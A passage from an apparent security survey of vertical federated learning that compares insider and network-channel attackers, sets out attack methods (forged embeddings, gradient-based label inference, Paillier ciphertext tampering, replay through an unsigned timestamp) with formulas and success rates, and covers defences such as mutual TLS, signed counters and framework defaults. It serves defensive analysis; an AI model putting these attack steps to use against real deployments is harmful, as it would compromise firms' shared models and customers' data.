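The insider may have been more successful with ten parties because the honest parties' 90% of the features was split among nine bottom models, each of which can pick up only combinations within its own data. One party with 90% of a picture can recognise most of a car, while nine parties with a tenth each may have only fragments, which the top model has to fit together. The honest embeddings may then indicate the right answer less clearly and be easier to override. The lack of an honest party large enough to dominate the prediction is not a sufficient explanation, because if the top model simply added up the evidence from each feature, dividing the features among more parties would change nothing. Qiu and colleagues did not test this, and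 their experiment covered only one tabular dataset and CIFAR-10.

*VGFL-SA* (2025), a study of insiders in vertical learning on graphs (networks of linked records), found results similar to those of Yao and colleagues. With one malicious client, the attack grew weaker as more clients joined, and the study suggests that the honest clients' information may cancel out the false information. With four clients in total, the attack grew stronger as more of them were malicious. On Cora, a network of research papers, the model's accuracy was 62.4% with one malicious client, 56.8% with two and 55.2% with three, so the second did more additional damage than the third.

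Adding clients should therefore protect a system when it reduces the share of the useful data that an attacker can reach. If a bank replaces one large partner with several small ones, a link that carries the same data as before may become more valuable to an attacker. Companies mostly build systems with two to four parties, where choosing which channels to corrupt is simple. With four clients, there are at most six patterns for any fixed number of corrupted channels, and a single link may carry a quarter of the features or more.

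## How attacks by a participant differ from attacks on the channel

In a system of two to four firms, being one of the firms is as useful to an attacker as having access to a firm's link. The finance company doesn't have to break into anything to get an applicant approved, because it computes the embedding itself and can upload any vector it likes. An insider and a channel attacker can send the server the same false embedding, but they have different ways of working out what it should be.

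| | Insider | Channel attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Features and bottom model | Has its own, and can retrain the model or test inputs on it | Has neither, and sees only embeddings in transit |
| Part in training | Takes part from the start and receives gradients | None in Yao and colleagues' model, though an attacker already on the link could record or alter training messages |
| Labels | Usually none by right, but often buys or infers a few | None at the start |
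| Feedback | Whatever the system returns to that party: probabilities, a label or nothing | Whatever crosses the corrupted links; Yao and colleagues' method needs probabilities |
| Number of positions controlled | Usually one | Up to C |
| Freedom to switch clients | None | Can pick a new set of channels each round |
| Effect of authentication | None, because the insider has valid keys | Shuts the attacker out unless it obtains a client's keys |

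Some insiders differ from this pattern. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* considers several colluding adversaries, and Shen, Huang and colleagues, in *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, study a malicious client without label information. But authentication does not stop any of them. A valid signature shows that the finance company sent an embedding and that nobody changed it on the way, but the company can also sign a false embedding that it made itself.

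### The first insider attacks

In 2022, Pang and colleagues showed that one party can sometimes find an input that decides the result whatever the other parties send. They called this an adversarial dominating input. In the loan example, suppose the bank's embeddings always add between −2 and 2 to the total. If the finance company uploads (1.0, 0.5), it adds 2.5, so the total stays above zero and the server approves every applicant.

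The attack changes the insider's features step by step to reach the wanted outcome and reduce the other parties' influence. Liu and Jiang point out a financial motive that only a participant would have. If payment depends on how much each party's data contributes, an insider that dominates the result also collects most of the reward. They object, though, that the attack requires a set of the other parties' inputs, which an insider would struggle to get. A channel attacker that reads several links would come closer to having these inputs, since it sees the other clients' embeddings, but not the features they were computed from.

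The generation attack of Qiu and colleagues needs no inputs from the other parties. The insider collects customers whom the model confidently places in one class, such as "refuse", and searches for a single embedding that moves them all to the target class t. It minimises

ℓ = max over i ≠ t of p_i − p_t

which falls below zero once t is the most likely class. The search starts from an embedding of zeros. At each step the insider picks a random customer and uses two queries to adjust one random coordinate. The default budget is 300 steps, or 600 queries. The insider makes all of them on other customers before the chosen applicant applies, whereas Yao and colleagues' attacker may need up to 2,000 on the applicant itself.

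The poisoning phase, in which the insider adds fixed noise to some of its training embeddings, helps the generation attack more than the replay attack. The search can then start from the noise, which the top model already associates with the target class, instead of from zeros. On CIFAR-10, with an insider that held half of every picture, poisoning only 50 pictures raised the generation attack's success rate from nearly 60% to over 90%. On a binary classifier, an insider with only 10% of the features came close to 90%.

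A channel attacker could run the search unchanged, because the search works directly on embeddings and needs only the probabilities. To run the poisoning phase, the attacker would have to be on the link during training and know which samples belong to the target class.

### When the server returns only a label

The insider gets less information in later work, and the server is better protected. In VTarbel, an attack by Tan and colleagues, the server returns only a predicted label, or a rejection if a detector flags the embeddings. The default detector is an autoencoder trained on honest embeddings. It rejects any input it cannot rebuild accurately, with the threshold set to reject about 5% of the training data.

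This detector greatly weakened the earlier attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, with the pixels treated as columns of a table, Pang and colleagues' attack put 97.81% of samples in the target class without the detector and 16.19% with it. About 10% of samples belonged to that class anyway. A version of Qiu and colleagues' attack that used a substitute model instead of queries fell from 83.68% to zero, because the detector rejected all of its forged embeddings.

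VTarbel avoids this by behaving honestly at first:

1. The insider sorts its unlabelled samples into clusters and picks a small set that represents the whole collection well. It submits honest embeddings for these and notes the labels that come back.
2. It trains its own detector on the accepted embeddings. It also attaches a small network to its bottom model and trains the combination to predict the labels, which gives it a substitute for the joint model.
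3. It changes the features x of each remaining sample to minimise J(x) = ℓ(f_sur(x), t) + λφ(x), where f_sur is the substitute, t is the target label, φ is the anomaly score from the insider's own detector and λ sets the balance between the two.

In a two-party test on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 networks as the bottom models, the insider used 1,000 of its 10,000 samples for preparation. The target label was assigned to 90.28% of the samples, compared with 60.58% for Pang and colleagues' attack. The 90.28% includes the 1,000 unaltered samples, only about 9% of which would have received the target label. The attack must therefore have worked on about 99% of the samples it altered, though some of these already belonged to the target class. The attack worked just as well when the insider's detector was of a different type from the server's. It did much worse on MNIST digits in table form, where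 38.84% of the samples received the target label.

When the server used a stricter threshold, the 30th percentile of training scores, and the attacker still assumed the 95th, the attack's success rate fell to 29.25%. But that threshold would also reject about 70% of the honest training embeddings.

The attack assumes that the insider can choose which samples the system scores first. In many systems the bank would choose, since it requests the predictions. But the choice is not essential. When Tan and colleagues picked the preparation samples at random, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was still 81.67%.

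This makes VTarbel the easiest of the recent attacks for a channel attacker to copy. Where the server returns labels to the clients, both the embeddings and the labels cross the link, and the attacker can record them without sending any queries. It could then train a small network and a detector on the recordings, and optimise the embedding directly without having the bottom model. Nobody has tested this version. The insider's forgeries always pass through a real bottom model, whereas a channel attacker that edits the embedding directly could create vectors that the model cannot produce, and would depend more on its estimate of the detector.

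The insider could also skip the training and replay a recorded embedding that received the target label. Tan and colleagues tested this with the detector running. The replay attack had a success rate of 40.73% on CIFAR-10 and 73.14% on TREC, a set of questions sorted into six types. The full attack reached 90.97% on TREC. A basic replay attack therefore still has a fair chance of success when the probabilities are hidden and a detector is added.

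### When the attacker gets no feedback

When a system returns nothing to the parties that supply features, a channel attacker that arrives after training can learn very little, but an insider still has what it learned during training.

PGAC, from Liu and Jiang, doesn't query the server. The insider has no labels for the training data, but has labelled pictures from another source, such as an online shop's product photos when the joint model works on webcam pictures. These pictures cover the same classes and some irrelevant ones. The insider uses its bottom model to turn both sets of pictures into embeddings, and uses training to make the embeddings from the two sources similar. It gives a low weight to classes that never seem to occur in the joint system's data. It then uses the results to build a substitute for the top model.

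To bring the substitute closer to the real top model, the insider uses the gradients that it received from the server during training. Part of the substitute's training loss is

‖g_A − g_t‖

where g_A is the gradient the server sent for a sample and g_t is the one the substitute would have sent. The insider then needs to prepare for strong evidence from the other parties, whose data it cannot see. It takes outside pictures, emphasises the regions that matter most for classification, and treats them as the other side's input. Finally, it alters its own picture until the substitute predicts the target class and the other side's input hardly affects the result.

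When two parties each held half of every picture, PGAC succeeded 95.60% of the time on Office-31, a collection of photos of office objects, and 89.44% on the larger DomainNet. An attacker with real training data and real inputs from the other party reached 99.85% and 92.85%. When Liu and Jiang reran the older attacks on Office-31 without queries or data from the training domain, Pang and colleagues' attack reached 63.77% and Qiu and colleagues' reached 65.60%.

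Liu and Jiang left half of each picture with the party that held the labels and divided the rest among the attacker and up to 32 honest parties. With 32 honest parties, the attacker had about 1.5% of the features but still succeeded 85.18% of the time. This is the most surprising result, and it is hard to reconcile with other insider studies, in which a small share of the features usually meant a weak attack. Liu and Jiang report the test only for Office-31 and do not explain why the share mattered so little.

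The PGAC paper describes the attack as taking place only at prediction time, but its preparation relies on training. Adding enough noise to the gradients to change their direction counteracted the attack. A channel attacker could also record the gradients, but it has no bottom model to turn outside pictures into embeddings. To carry out PGAC, it would have to steal that model or build a good imitation.

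VeFIT is the attack from *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* that relies on a substitute top model and noise prepared in advance. Its aim is to make predictions wrong, without choosing a particular outcome. The insider trains the substitute on a small set of labels that it has inferred from training messages. It then computes the noise for its data, and a set of changes to its bottom model, by minimising

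λ₁‖ĥ − h‖ + λ₂ · (−log(1 − p_y))

Here h is the honest embedding, ĥ is the altered one and p_y is the probability that the substitute gives the correct label. The first term keeps ĥ close to h, and the second makes the correct label less likely. At prediction time, the insider only runs the altered model on the altered data, so the attack causes no noticeable delay.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with every sample attacked |
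|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.97% | 54.22% |
| Credit-card fraud | 97.97% | 48.64% |
| Medical images | 97.26% | 61.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.99% | 34.67% |

The average fall is 34.49 percentage points. In a separate test where half of the samples were false, three existing detectors caught only 29.28% of the false ones on average. These detectors were designed for attacks on training, so the result is weaker evidence about detectors built for predictions. The experiments also gave the insider 10% of the training labels, a large share for a party that is supposed to have none.

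A channel attacker could use a simplified version, adding a fixed vector to every passing embedding or running each one through a small network trained in advance. This version needs no queries during the attack, so it would suit an attacker with little time. But the attacker would first have to get labels from the messages it overhears.

### Labels that leak through gradients

He and Chang (2025), in *HASSLE*, show how easily training messages can reveal labels. For a top model with a single layer of weights w, the gradient that a party receives for customer i is

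∂ℓ/∂h_i = wᵀ(s_i − y_i)

where s_i is the list of predicted probabilities and y_i has a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. In the loan example, the finance company's gradient was (0.95, 0.475) for an applicant whom the bank should have refused. If the correct answer had been "approve", it would have been (−1.05, −0.525), which points the opposite way. Anyone who can see the gradients and knows one customer's label can therefore work out all the others.

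The pattern is weaker with more classes and layers, but it doesn't disappear. The insider in He and Chang's attack knows one training sample from the target class. It ignores the first pass through the training data, when the top model's weights are still close to random. Over the next several passes, it measures the angle between the known sample's gradient and every other sample's gradient. It then averages these angles for each sample and selects the samples whose gradients are closest in direction to the known one. With a three-layer top model, all the samples it selected on each of five datasets belonged to the target class. Accuracy fell to 41.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, when the top model had five layers.

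A channel attacker could also carry out this step, because it requires no features or bottom model. The attacker would need to have recorded a client's gradients throughout training and to know the outcome for one customer in the target class.

### Hijacking the model through training

HASSLE uses the inferred labels to plant a false embedding while the model is still learning. The insider starts with the embedding of a sample from the target class. Whenever one of the selected samples comes up in training, it uploads this vector in place of the honest embedding. The server returns a gradient that shows how to make the vector a stronger signal for the target class, and the insider updates it:

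h_adv ← h_adv − average of the returned gradients

The insider also scales the vector down to the average length of its embeddings so that the vector doesn't stand out. The top model learns to associate the vector with the target class, while the insider uses the server's gradients to improve the forged vector. On CIFAR-10, the insider did this with only 2.5% of the training samples.

The insider has one more advantage, which is control of its own bottom model. Before joint training begins, it trains that model on its unlabelled data, so that its embeddings are informative from the start and the top model comes to rely on them. He and Chang tested the effect of each step with two parties on CIFAR-10:

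| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replace the embedding with one from a known target-class sample | 44.9% |
| Plant and improve a false embedding during training | 81.8% |
| Do the same with a pre-trained bottom model | 99.8% |

The joint model's accuracy rose from 81.1% to 83.2% with the full attack, because the better bottom model also helped the honest prediction. A bank that watched only for falling accuracy would have welcomed this partner. (In these tests, He and Chang gave the insider correct labels, so the figures do not include any errors from the inference step.)

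The three rows also suggest roughly what a channel attacker could copy. To replace an embedding, the attacker needs one good recording. To plant one, the attacker must change uploads and read the returned gradients throughout training. The honest client would then update its bottom model with gradients computed for the false vector. This may do little harm because so few samples are altered, but nobody has tested it. Only a participant can pre-train the bottom model.

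The attack was weaker with more parties. With four parties, the full version succeeded 52.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 91.6% on ImageNette, whose pictures are larger. Its success also depended on how much of the top model's input came from the attacker. When He and Chang gave a two-party attacker less than 30% of each picture and reduced its share of the combined embedding to match, the attack did badly on all three image datasets tested.

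### Wrecking the model and then behaving honestly

An attacker may want the joint model to fail altogether. *Breaking Cross-View Associations* (Tasneem, 2026) describes an attack in which one of two parties sorts its training samples into clusters that roughly match the classes. It then uploads embeddings from the most distant cluster in place of the correct ones. If the classes were handwritten digits, the server might regularly receive one party's half of a 1 with the other party's half of an 8.

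The top model learns these false combinations as if they were real. After training, the attacker sends honest embeddings, which don't match what the model learned, so its predictions fail. Every false embedding came from real data, and the detectors that Tasneem tested flagged at most 1.5% of them.

On MNIST, accuracy under attack was 42.3% in one of the study's tables and 46.04% in another. Tasneem gives no accuracy for an honest system, but swapping individual samples at random left accuracy at 88.71%, so the honest figure was probably at least that high. The loss therefore came from swapping whole classes consistently. Accuracy was lower when the attacker had more labels, falling from 78.2% with 0.5% of its data labelled to 31.1% with 10%. The study is only three pages long and covers three small datasets.

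A channel attacker could swap embeddings in transit during training and would not need access afterward. But the honest client keeps learning, so it would receive gradients for embeddings it never sent and apply them to the wrong customers, which could add to the damage or partly undo it. The attacker would also have to keep sorting embeddings into clusters as the client's model changed, whereas Tasneem's insider sorts them with an encoder it trains itself.

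### What a lone insider lacks

An insider can do little about the value of its own data. If it holds the less informative part of each record, it can poison the training or improve its bottom model, but it cannot switch to a more informative part. A channel attacker with access to several links can look for the most useful ones, either with E-TS or by guessing from the task. A lone insider with less informative data would be limited to the equivalent of the worst pattern in Yao and colleagues' tests.

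Controlling several links also leaves less honest evidence for the attacker to overcome. A channel attacker can do this without anyone's consent. Insiders could achieve the same effect by colluding, but each additional firm would need a reason to join and might report the plan.

The honest clients do not know that a channel attacker has altered their messages. If the finance company's embeddings look suspicious, the bank will probably blame the finance company and may demand its fees back, even though the company did nothing wrong. A channel attacker has no contract or reputation to lose, so it can take more risks than an insider.

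But honest clients can also provide evidence of an attack. The finance company can keep a copy of every embedding it sent, and comparing those copies with the server's records would reveal any change made in transit. This comparison would not detect an insider, whose records would match the server's exactly. Detecting an insider requires checking the computation itself, for example with the auditing proposed against VeFIT.

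### Which attacker is stronger

At a single client's position, an insider is stronger than a channel attacker. The insider sees every message that an attacker on the client's link would see and can send the server the same false embeddings, but it also has the features and the bottom model and takes part in training. The channel attacker's ability to switch between links doesn't help in a two-party system with only one link. Tan and colleagues add that in practice the party supplying features often holds more of them than the party with the labels, which would make such an insider especially powerful.

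A participant has the greatest advantage over an outsider when the links are properly authenticated, because an outsider without keys cannot alter the messages. The advantage is also large when the server returns no predictions, because PGAC and VeFIT still work, while an attacker who reached the link only after training would have almost nothing to learn from.

An attacker on the channel can be stronger than a participant when several clients each hold a modest share of the useful data, the links are unprotected and the predictions come back over them. It can then choose the most useful links to attack and control more than one. If the server also accepts many queries for the same sample, the attacker can make up for its lack of training data by trial and error. Otherwise, it can use recorded embeddings and labels if it has time to collect enough of them.

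The published success rates do not show how large either advantage is, because the attackers were tested under different conditions. In the FashionMNIST tests with seven clients, Yao and colleagues mostly gave their attacker two strips of each picture, or about 29%, and limited how far it could change each number. Most of the insiders held half of the features, and many faced a looser limit or none. None of these studies ran both kinds of attacker against the same model, or tested an insider that also controlled another client's link, which would combine the advantages of both.

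## Encrypting, signing and time-stamping the messages

A channel attacker depends on poorly protected links. Standard cryptography can protect a link against almost everything such an attacker does, but each kind of protection stops a different act:

| What the attacker does | Property that stops it | Usual means |
|---|---|---|
| Reads embeddings, probabilities or gradients | Confidentiality | Encryption |
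| Alters a message, or sends its own in a client's name | Integrity and authentication | A signature or message authentication code |
| Sends an old message again | Freshness | A counter, timestamp or random number that the signature covers |
| Drops or delays a message | None of these | – |

Integrity means that the receiver can detect any change to a message, and authentication means that the receiver can tell who sent it. A short tag usually provides both. The sender computes the tag from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it. The tag is a message authentication code if both ends share the key, and a signature if only the sender has the secret key and anyone can check the tag with a matching public key.

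Checking that a message is fresh requires a separate mechanism, because the tag on an old message stays valid. The sender has to include a value that changes with each message, and the tag has to cover that value. If the tag doesn't cover it, an attacker can put a new timestamp on an old message.

The attacker in Yao and colleagues' paper has to both read and alter messages. If the firms only encrypt the messages, the attacker can't see the probabilities, so it no longer knows whether its changes help. If they only sign them, the server rejects any forgery, but the attacker can still read every embedding and prediction, which may be a serious privacy breach.

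### How TLS protects a link

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind HTTPS, provides all three properties. *RFC 8446* (Rescorla, 2018) specified the current version, TLS 1.3. In July 2026, the IETF, which sets Internet standards, replaced that document with a lightly revised one, Rescorla's *RFC 9846*. *RFC 9846* states that the protection should hold even if the attacker completely controls the network.

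A connection between the finance company and the server starts like this:

1. The finance company's computer sends a random number and its half of a key exchange.
2. The server replies with its own random number and its own half. Both sides can now compute the same secret keys, which an eavesdropper cannot, and they encrypt everything that follows.
3. The server sends its certificate and signs the whole exchange so far with its private key. If it asks for the client's certificate, the client sends one and signs too.
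4. Each side sends an authentication code computed over the whole exchange.

The parties then send embeddings and predictions as encrypted records, each with its own integrity check. If an attacker changes a record, the check fails and the connection closes, so the attacker can only interrupt the service. A record copied from an earlier connection also fails the check, because the new connection's random numbers produce different keys.

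The client's signature in step 3 is optional. Without it, an attacker still cannot get between the two parties, because the client would detect that the attacker lacks the server's private key. But the attacker could connect to the server itself, claim to be the finance company and upload invented embeddings, though it would not see the company's real ones. Mutual TLS requires both sides to prove who they are, which prevents this unless the attacker has stolen a key.

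If mutual TLS runs all the way between the computers that hold the bottom and top models, and the keys are safe, Yao and colleagues' attack cannot start. The attacker has no access to the embeddings it would alter or the probabilities that would guide it. The attacker can still block messages, and can see when they are sent and roughly how long they are, because TLS does not hide timing or length by default.

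### The exception for early data

TLS 1.3 has an optional feature called early data, or 0-RTT, which gives weaker protection against replay. A client that has connected before can reuse a key from the earlier connection and send data in its first message, before the server has replied, which saves one round trip. The client has not yet received the server's new random number, so nothing in the data ties it to this connection. Rescorla warns that TLS does not guarantee protection against replay of such data between connections.

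An attacker could therefore copy an encrypted upload and send it to the server again without being able to read it. If the upload contains the applicant's ID, the server would only score the same person twice, which might lead to an extra charge. The result could be worse if the server matched embeddings to applicants by order of arrival, because an old embedding could then count towards a different person's application.

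This is easy to avoid. Trail of Bits' *What Application Developers Need To Know About TLS Early Data (0RTT)* (2019) explains that in OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, early data stays off unless a developer enables it. Two firms that keep a connection open all day would gain almost nothing from it.

### Why encryption alone is not enough

Some systems use homomorphic encryption so that the server can compute on embeddings it cannot read. With an additively homomorphic scheme, anyone can combine two encrypted numbers into an encryption of their sum, so an attacker on the channel can alter an encrypted embedding without decrypting it.

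The Paillier scheme, which dates from 1999, shows how. The public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a whole number m, the sender picks a random r and computes

Enc(m) = (1 + n)^m · r^n mod n²

where "mod n²" means the remainder after dividing by n². Multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the exponents of (1 + n), so the result is an encryption of the sum.

Take n = 15, which is far too small to be secure but easy to check, so that n² = 225. The first number in the finance company's embedding is 0.3, which the company writes as 3 tenths. With r = 2, it sends

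Enc(3) = 16³ · 2¹⁵ mod 225 = 53

The attacker cannot decrypt 53. It encrypts 2 tenths with the public key and r = 4, which gives 94, and multiplies the two:

53 · 94 mod 225 = 32

The holder of the private key decrypts 32 as 5, so the embedding now starts with 0.5 instead of 0.3. This number has a weight of 2.0 in the first loan example, so the total rises from −0.1 to 0.3 and the probability of "approve" rises from 0.475 to 0.57. The attacker has got the loan approved without learning any of the numbers in the embedding.

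The attacker must know in advance that raising the first number helps. If the prediction also comes back encrypted, Yao and colleagues' method of trying changes and watching the result doesn't work. An attacker that only wants wrong predictions has an easier task, because it can add a large random vector or replace the whole embedding with one it encrypted itself.

TLS 1.3 does not have this weakness because, as Rescorla notes, every encryption algorithm left in it also authenticates the data. A system that uses homomorphic encryption can get the same protection by sending the encrypted embeddings through TLS or by signing them.

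### A protocol that signs encrypted embeddings

Khan and colleagues sign the messages in their protocol for the U-shaped heartbeat classifier. During setup, each party creates one key pair for ordinary encryption and another for signatures, and the client also creates keys for homomorphic encryption. The parties need synchronised clocks.

Each training step then takes four messages. In the table, H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and ‖ means that the items are joined end to end:

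| Message | Direction | Contents besides the signature | Hash that the sender signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client → server | Time t₁, encrypted evaluation key, encrypted embedding | H(evaluation key ‖ encrypted embedding) |
| 2 | Server → client | Time t₂, encrypted output of the server's layer | H(t₂ ‖ encrypted output) |
| 3 | Client → server | Time t₃, encrypted gradients for the server's layer | H(t₃ ‖ gradients) |
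| 4 | Server → client | Time t₄, encrypted gradients for the client's layers | H(t₄ ‖ gradients) |

The evaluation key allows the server to compute on encrypted embeddings but not to decrypt them. The receiver of each message checks the time and the signature, and stops the protocol if either is wrong. (The printed formulas have the server sign message 3 and the client sign message 4, and they encrypt message 3 with the client's key. These look like misprints, because the text has the server decrypt message 3 with its own private key.)

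The attacker in Khan and colleagues' model can read all traffic and alter or replace any message, but does not block communication. This limit makes little practical difference, because the attacker can make the receiver stop by replacing a message with nonsense.

The paper claims that this attacker can learn nothing from the messages except when the parties sent them, and cannot tamper with any message unnoticed. Its proof of the first claim is that the attacker would have to break one of the encryption schemes to learn more. But the signatures in messages 3 and 4 cover the unencrypted gradients, so anyone with the public verification key can test whether a guess at the gradients is right. This leak is small because the gradients contain far too many numbers to guess in practice, but it makes the first claim too strong as stated.

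For the second part, Khan and colleagues consider two ways to tamper with a message. The attacker could create its own message, which is easy to encrypt but requires a forged signature, or replay an old one. They argue that replay also requires a forged signature, because every message contains the current time both at the start and in the signed hash.

### The missing timestamp

That argument does not hold for message 1, which carries the embedding. Its signed hash covers the evaluation key and the encrypted embedding but not the time t₁, which is sent in the message unprotected.

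Suppose the attacker records a message 1 that the client sends on Monday. On Friday, the attacker intercepts a new message 1 and sends the server Monday's message instead, with Friday's time at the front. The server finds that the time is current and that the signature is still valid, because the signed hash never contained a time. It therefore processes Monday's embedding and sends back a correctly signed and dated answer, which the client has no reason to doubt.

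The attacker can do this with any embedding the client has signed, as long as the client still uses the same homomorphic keys. The client creates these keys once, at setup, so they could stay in use for a long time. If the client had changed the keys, it would decrypt the server's answer into meaningless numbers.

Khan and colleagues wrote the protocol for training, but its first two messages could also be used for prediction. If the system monitored a heart patient, an attacker could replay a recording from a healthy day to hide a dangerous rhythm. The attacker would not have to decrypt anything, but would need another way to know which day was healthy. A replay during training would make the client compare the server's output for an old batch of heartbeats with the labels of the current batch, and both parties would then adjust their layers based on the wrong errors. Nobody has measured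 how much damage this would do.

The omission is probably a slip, since the other three hashes include the time and the proof assumes that all four do. But software written from the formula would have the flaw. The repair is to sign

H(t₁ ‖ evaluation key ‖ encrypted embedding)

An attacker could still replay a timestamped message for a short time, because the server has to accept messages that are slightly old. Khan and colleagues do not state how old. Their training set of 13,245 heartbeats makes about 3,300 batches of four. Their fastest encrypted run of the same model took 3,869 seconds, or about 1.2 seconds per batch. If the server accepted messages up to five seconds old, an attacker could replay an embedding from any of the last four batches or so.

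A counter closes this gap, because the server can reject any number it has already seen. An honest client would retry a lost message with the same number, so the server could answer with the stored reply. In VFL, the signature should also cover the sample ID, so nobody can attach one customer's embedding to another customer's application. The server's reply should include a hash of the request it answers, so an attacker can't swap two replies.

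### What the protection costs

Homomorphic encryption is extremely slow, and its cost can make cryptographic protection look less practical than it is. These are results from Khan and colleagues for the smaller of their two models on the same heartbeat data:

| Version | Training time per pass through the data | Test accuracy | Data sent per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, unencrypted | 8.56 seconds | 88.06% | 33 Mb |
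| Encrypted, most accurate settings | About 13,700 seconds | 85.41% | 4.49 Tb |
| Encrypted, fastest settings | 3,869 seconds | 70.12% | 0.16 Tb |

With the most accurate settings, training took about 1,600 times as long as without encryption and sent about 136,000 times as much data. The time comparison somewhat overstates the slowdown from encryption, because the unencrypted version ran on a graphics processor while the encrypted server ran on an ordinary one. Accuracy also depended heavily on the settings, and one combination reduced it to 22.65%. On a larger heartbeat dataset, the most accurate encrypted version lost only 2.26 percentage points of accuracy, but each pass took more than 20 hours.

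Khan and colleagues did not measure how much time their signatures add. Four messages per batch make about 13,200 messages per pass. If signing and checking each take a tenth of a millisecond, a cautious figure for a desktop computer, they add roughly three seconds or less per pass, which is noticeable next to 8.56 seconds but trivial next to an hour. Hashing the large encrypted embeddings would take longer than signing them, but far less time than computing on them. For small messages, TLS takes less time than signing each one, because it uses public-key signatures only when a connection starts and much faster shared-key checks after that.

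Firms worried only about the channel therefore don't need homomorphic encryption, because TLS hides the embeddings from outsiders with very little overhead. Homomorphic encryption is for clients that don't trust the server to see their embeddings. Khan and colleagues' version works with only one client, and they note that several clients would need a scheme that handles more than one key.

### When TLS stops before the server

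TLS protects messages only between the two computers that set up the connection. Many companies place a gateway at the edge of their network, which decrypts incoming traffic and passes it on. Anyone who controls the gateway, or the unencrypted connection behind it, can do everything that Yao and colleagues assume their attacker can do, on every link that passes through that point.

NVIDIA FLARE, a software framework for federated learning, supports this layout. NVIDIA's *Communication Security* gives a sample configuration in which clients use TLS to reach a proxy while the server accepts unencrypted connections. NVIDIA makes the operator responsible for keeping messages confidential and unaltered along the whole path.

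FLARE also authenticates every message separately, but this does not protect the contents. When a client logs in, the server gives it a token and a signature, which the client puts in the headers of all its later messages. NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.private.fed.authenticator* (2025) shows that the server checks this signature against only the client's name and the token. A dishonest proxy could therefore change the embedding and still pass the check, as long as it left the name, token and signature unchanged. The check does not prevent replay either, because the same token stays valid across messages. NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.fuel.sec.authn* (2025), which adds these headers to outgoing messages, also does not sign the contents.

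Flower, another widely used framework, has a similar limitation. According to Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes*, each client signs a timestamp and the server checks it, which is meant to prevent impersonation and replay. A signature over the timestamp alone does not protect the embedding sent with it, so a proxy that can read the traffic could keep a fresh timestamp and replace the rest of the message.

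TLS protects the contents in both frameworks, so these gaps don't matter on a direct TLS connection. If a gateway is unavoidable, the client should sign the embedding itself, together with the sample ID and a counter, and the program that runs the top model should check the signature. The gateway could still read the embedding but not change it. Also encrypting the message for that program would stop the gateway from reading it.

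### What the frameworks do by default

Good protection is no use if nobody turns it on. The official documentation of three frameworks describes different starting points:

| Framework | Encryption between the parties | Check on who connects |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA FLARE | On by default | Mutual TLS by default |
| Flower | On by default | Any client may connect unless the operator requires registered keys |
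| SecretFlow | Absent from the basic production example | Absent from the basic production example |

FLARE has the safest default. It uses one-way TLS or unencrypted traffic only if an operator chooses either option, except in the simulator, which developers use for testing.

Flower's "--insecure" option turns encryption off, and the command reference warns operators to use it only if they understand the risks. Flower's *Enable TLS connections* builds on an introductory deployment guide that uses this option, so a team that stopped after the introductory guide would have an unencrypted system. Connections between Flower's own components on each side also remain unencrypted unless the operator sets up TLS for them, and Flower advises keeping these connections inside a trusted network.

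Flower accepts any client by default. If the server identifies firms by a number that each client supplies, an outsider could connect with its own key and claim to be the finance company. Flower can be set to accept only registered keys, which prevents this, but the setting works only with TLS.

SecretFlow, a framework for joint computation between institutions, needs the most care. The production example in SecretFlow's *Deployment* sets each party's address and port but contains no TLS settings. An older copy of the guide on GitHub explains that operators can add certificates for the links between parties, so TLS is optional. For business use, the official guide recommends a separate system, Kuscia, partly because it supports secure communication. Two firms that copied the basic example onto an open network could expose their messages to a channel attacker.

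These defaults suggest that the attack is more likely to succeed against a hurried or experimental deployment than against a carefully run one. They do not show how many real systems run without protection, because a production team might turn TLS on in SecretFlow or off in FLARE, and two firms might connect through a private network that encrypts everything.

### Stolen keys and dishonest owners

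What an attacker can do against mutual TLS depends on which private keys it has. With the finance company's key, it can pose as the company and upload false embeddings, but it can't read what the real company sends, because that requires posing as the server. To intercept and alter messages in both directions, it needs the private keys of both parties or the key of the authority that issues their certificates. With one-way TLS, it needs only the server's private key.

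The frameworks leave key storage to their users. NVIDIA distributes the keys in "startup kits" and states that the system's security depends on handling them safely. The certificates expire after 360 days, so a thief could use a stolen one for almost a year if nobody noticed. Flower lets an operator permanently remove a client, which then needs a new key pair to return.

An attacker who breaks into a client's computer, as in the attack on FATE that *Aegis* describes, can bypass TLS without stealing a key. Even correct authentication does not stop insiders, because they have valid keys.

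Encryption in transit does not protect the labels from a curious server either. In Khan and colleagues' protocol, the client does not share the labels, but message 3 includes the gradient of the loss with respect to the server's output. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this gradient is the same label-revealing difference as in *HASSLE*, and it is negative only for the correct class. If the model gives a normal heartbeat a 70% chance of being normal, the entry for "normal" is −0.3 and all the others are positive. Outsiders cannot read the message, but the server decrypts it and can work out the label of every heartbeat in the training data.

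## How many altered embeddings the server can tolerate

Encryption and signatures keep out an attacker who has no keys, but a false embedding can still reach the server through a stolen key, a compromised gateway or a dishonest client. The server then has only the embeddings to judge by. Whether it can make the right prediction depends on how many embeddings are false and how much information the genuine ones share.

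### Why the server cannot take a vote

In horizontal federated learning, every client sends an update to the same model, so the server can limit the effect of altered updates by taking a median or discarding outliers. Liu, Xie and colleagues point out in *CoPur* (2022) that these methods do not carry over to VFL. The first number in the bank's embedding might reflect a customer's savings, and the first number in the finance company's might reflect how often the customer trades shares, so a median of the two would be meaningless.

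Qiu and colleagues compare the situation to the Byzantine Generals Problem, in which generals must agree on a plan while traitors among them send false messages. With m traitors, agreement requires more than 3m generals in total. Even then, the plan they agree on may be wrong. A VFL server makes the prediction alone, so it needs to know which embeddings are true rather than reach agreement.

With only two clients, the server cannot tell which embedding was altered. Suppose that customers are either savers, whose true embeddings are a from the bank and a′ from the finance company, or traders, whose true embeddings are b and b′. If the server receives a from the bank and b′ from the finance company, the customer could be a saver with a false finance embedding or a trader with a false bank embedding. The server receives the same two vectors either way, so no rule can give the right answer in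 both cases. A third client's embedding could show which one is false, but only if that client's data also differs between savers and traders.

### How CoPur looks for the honest embeddings

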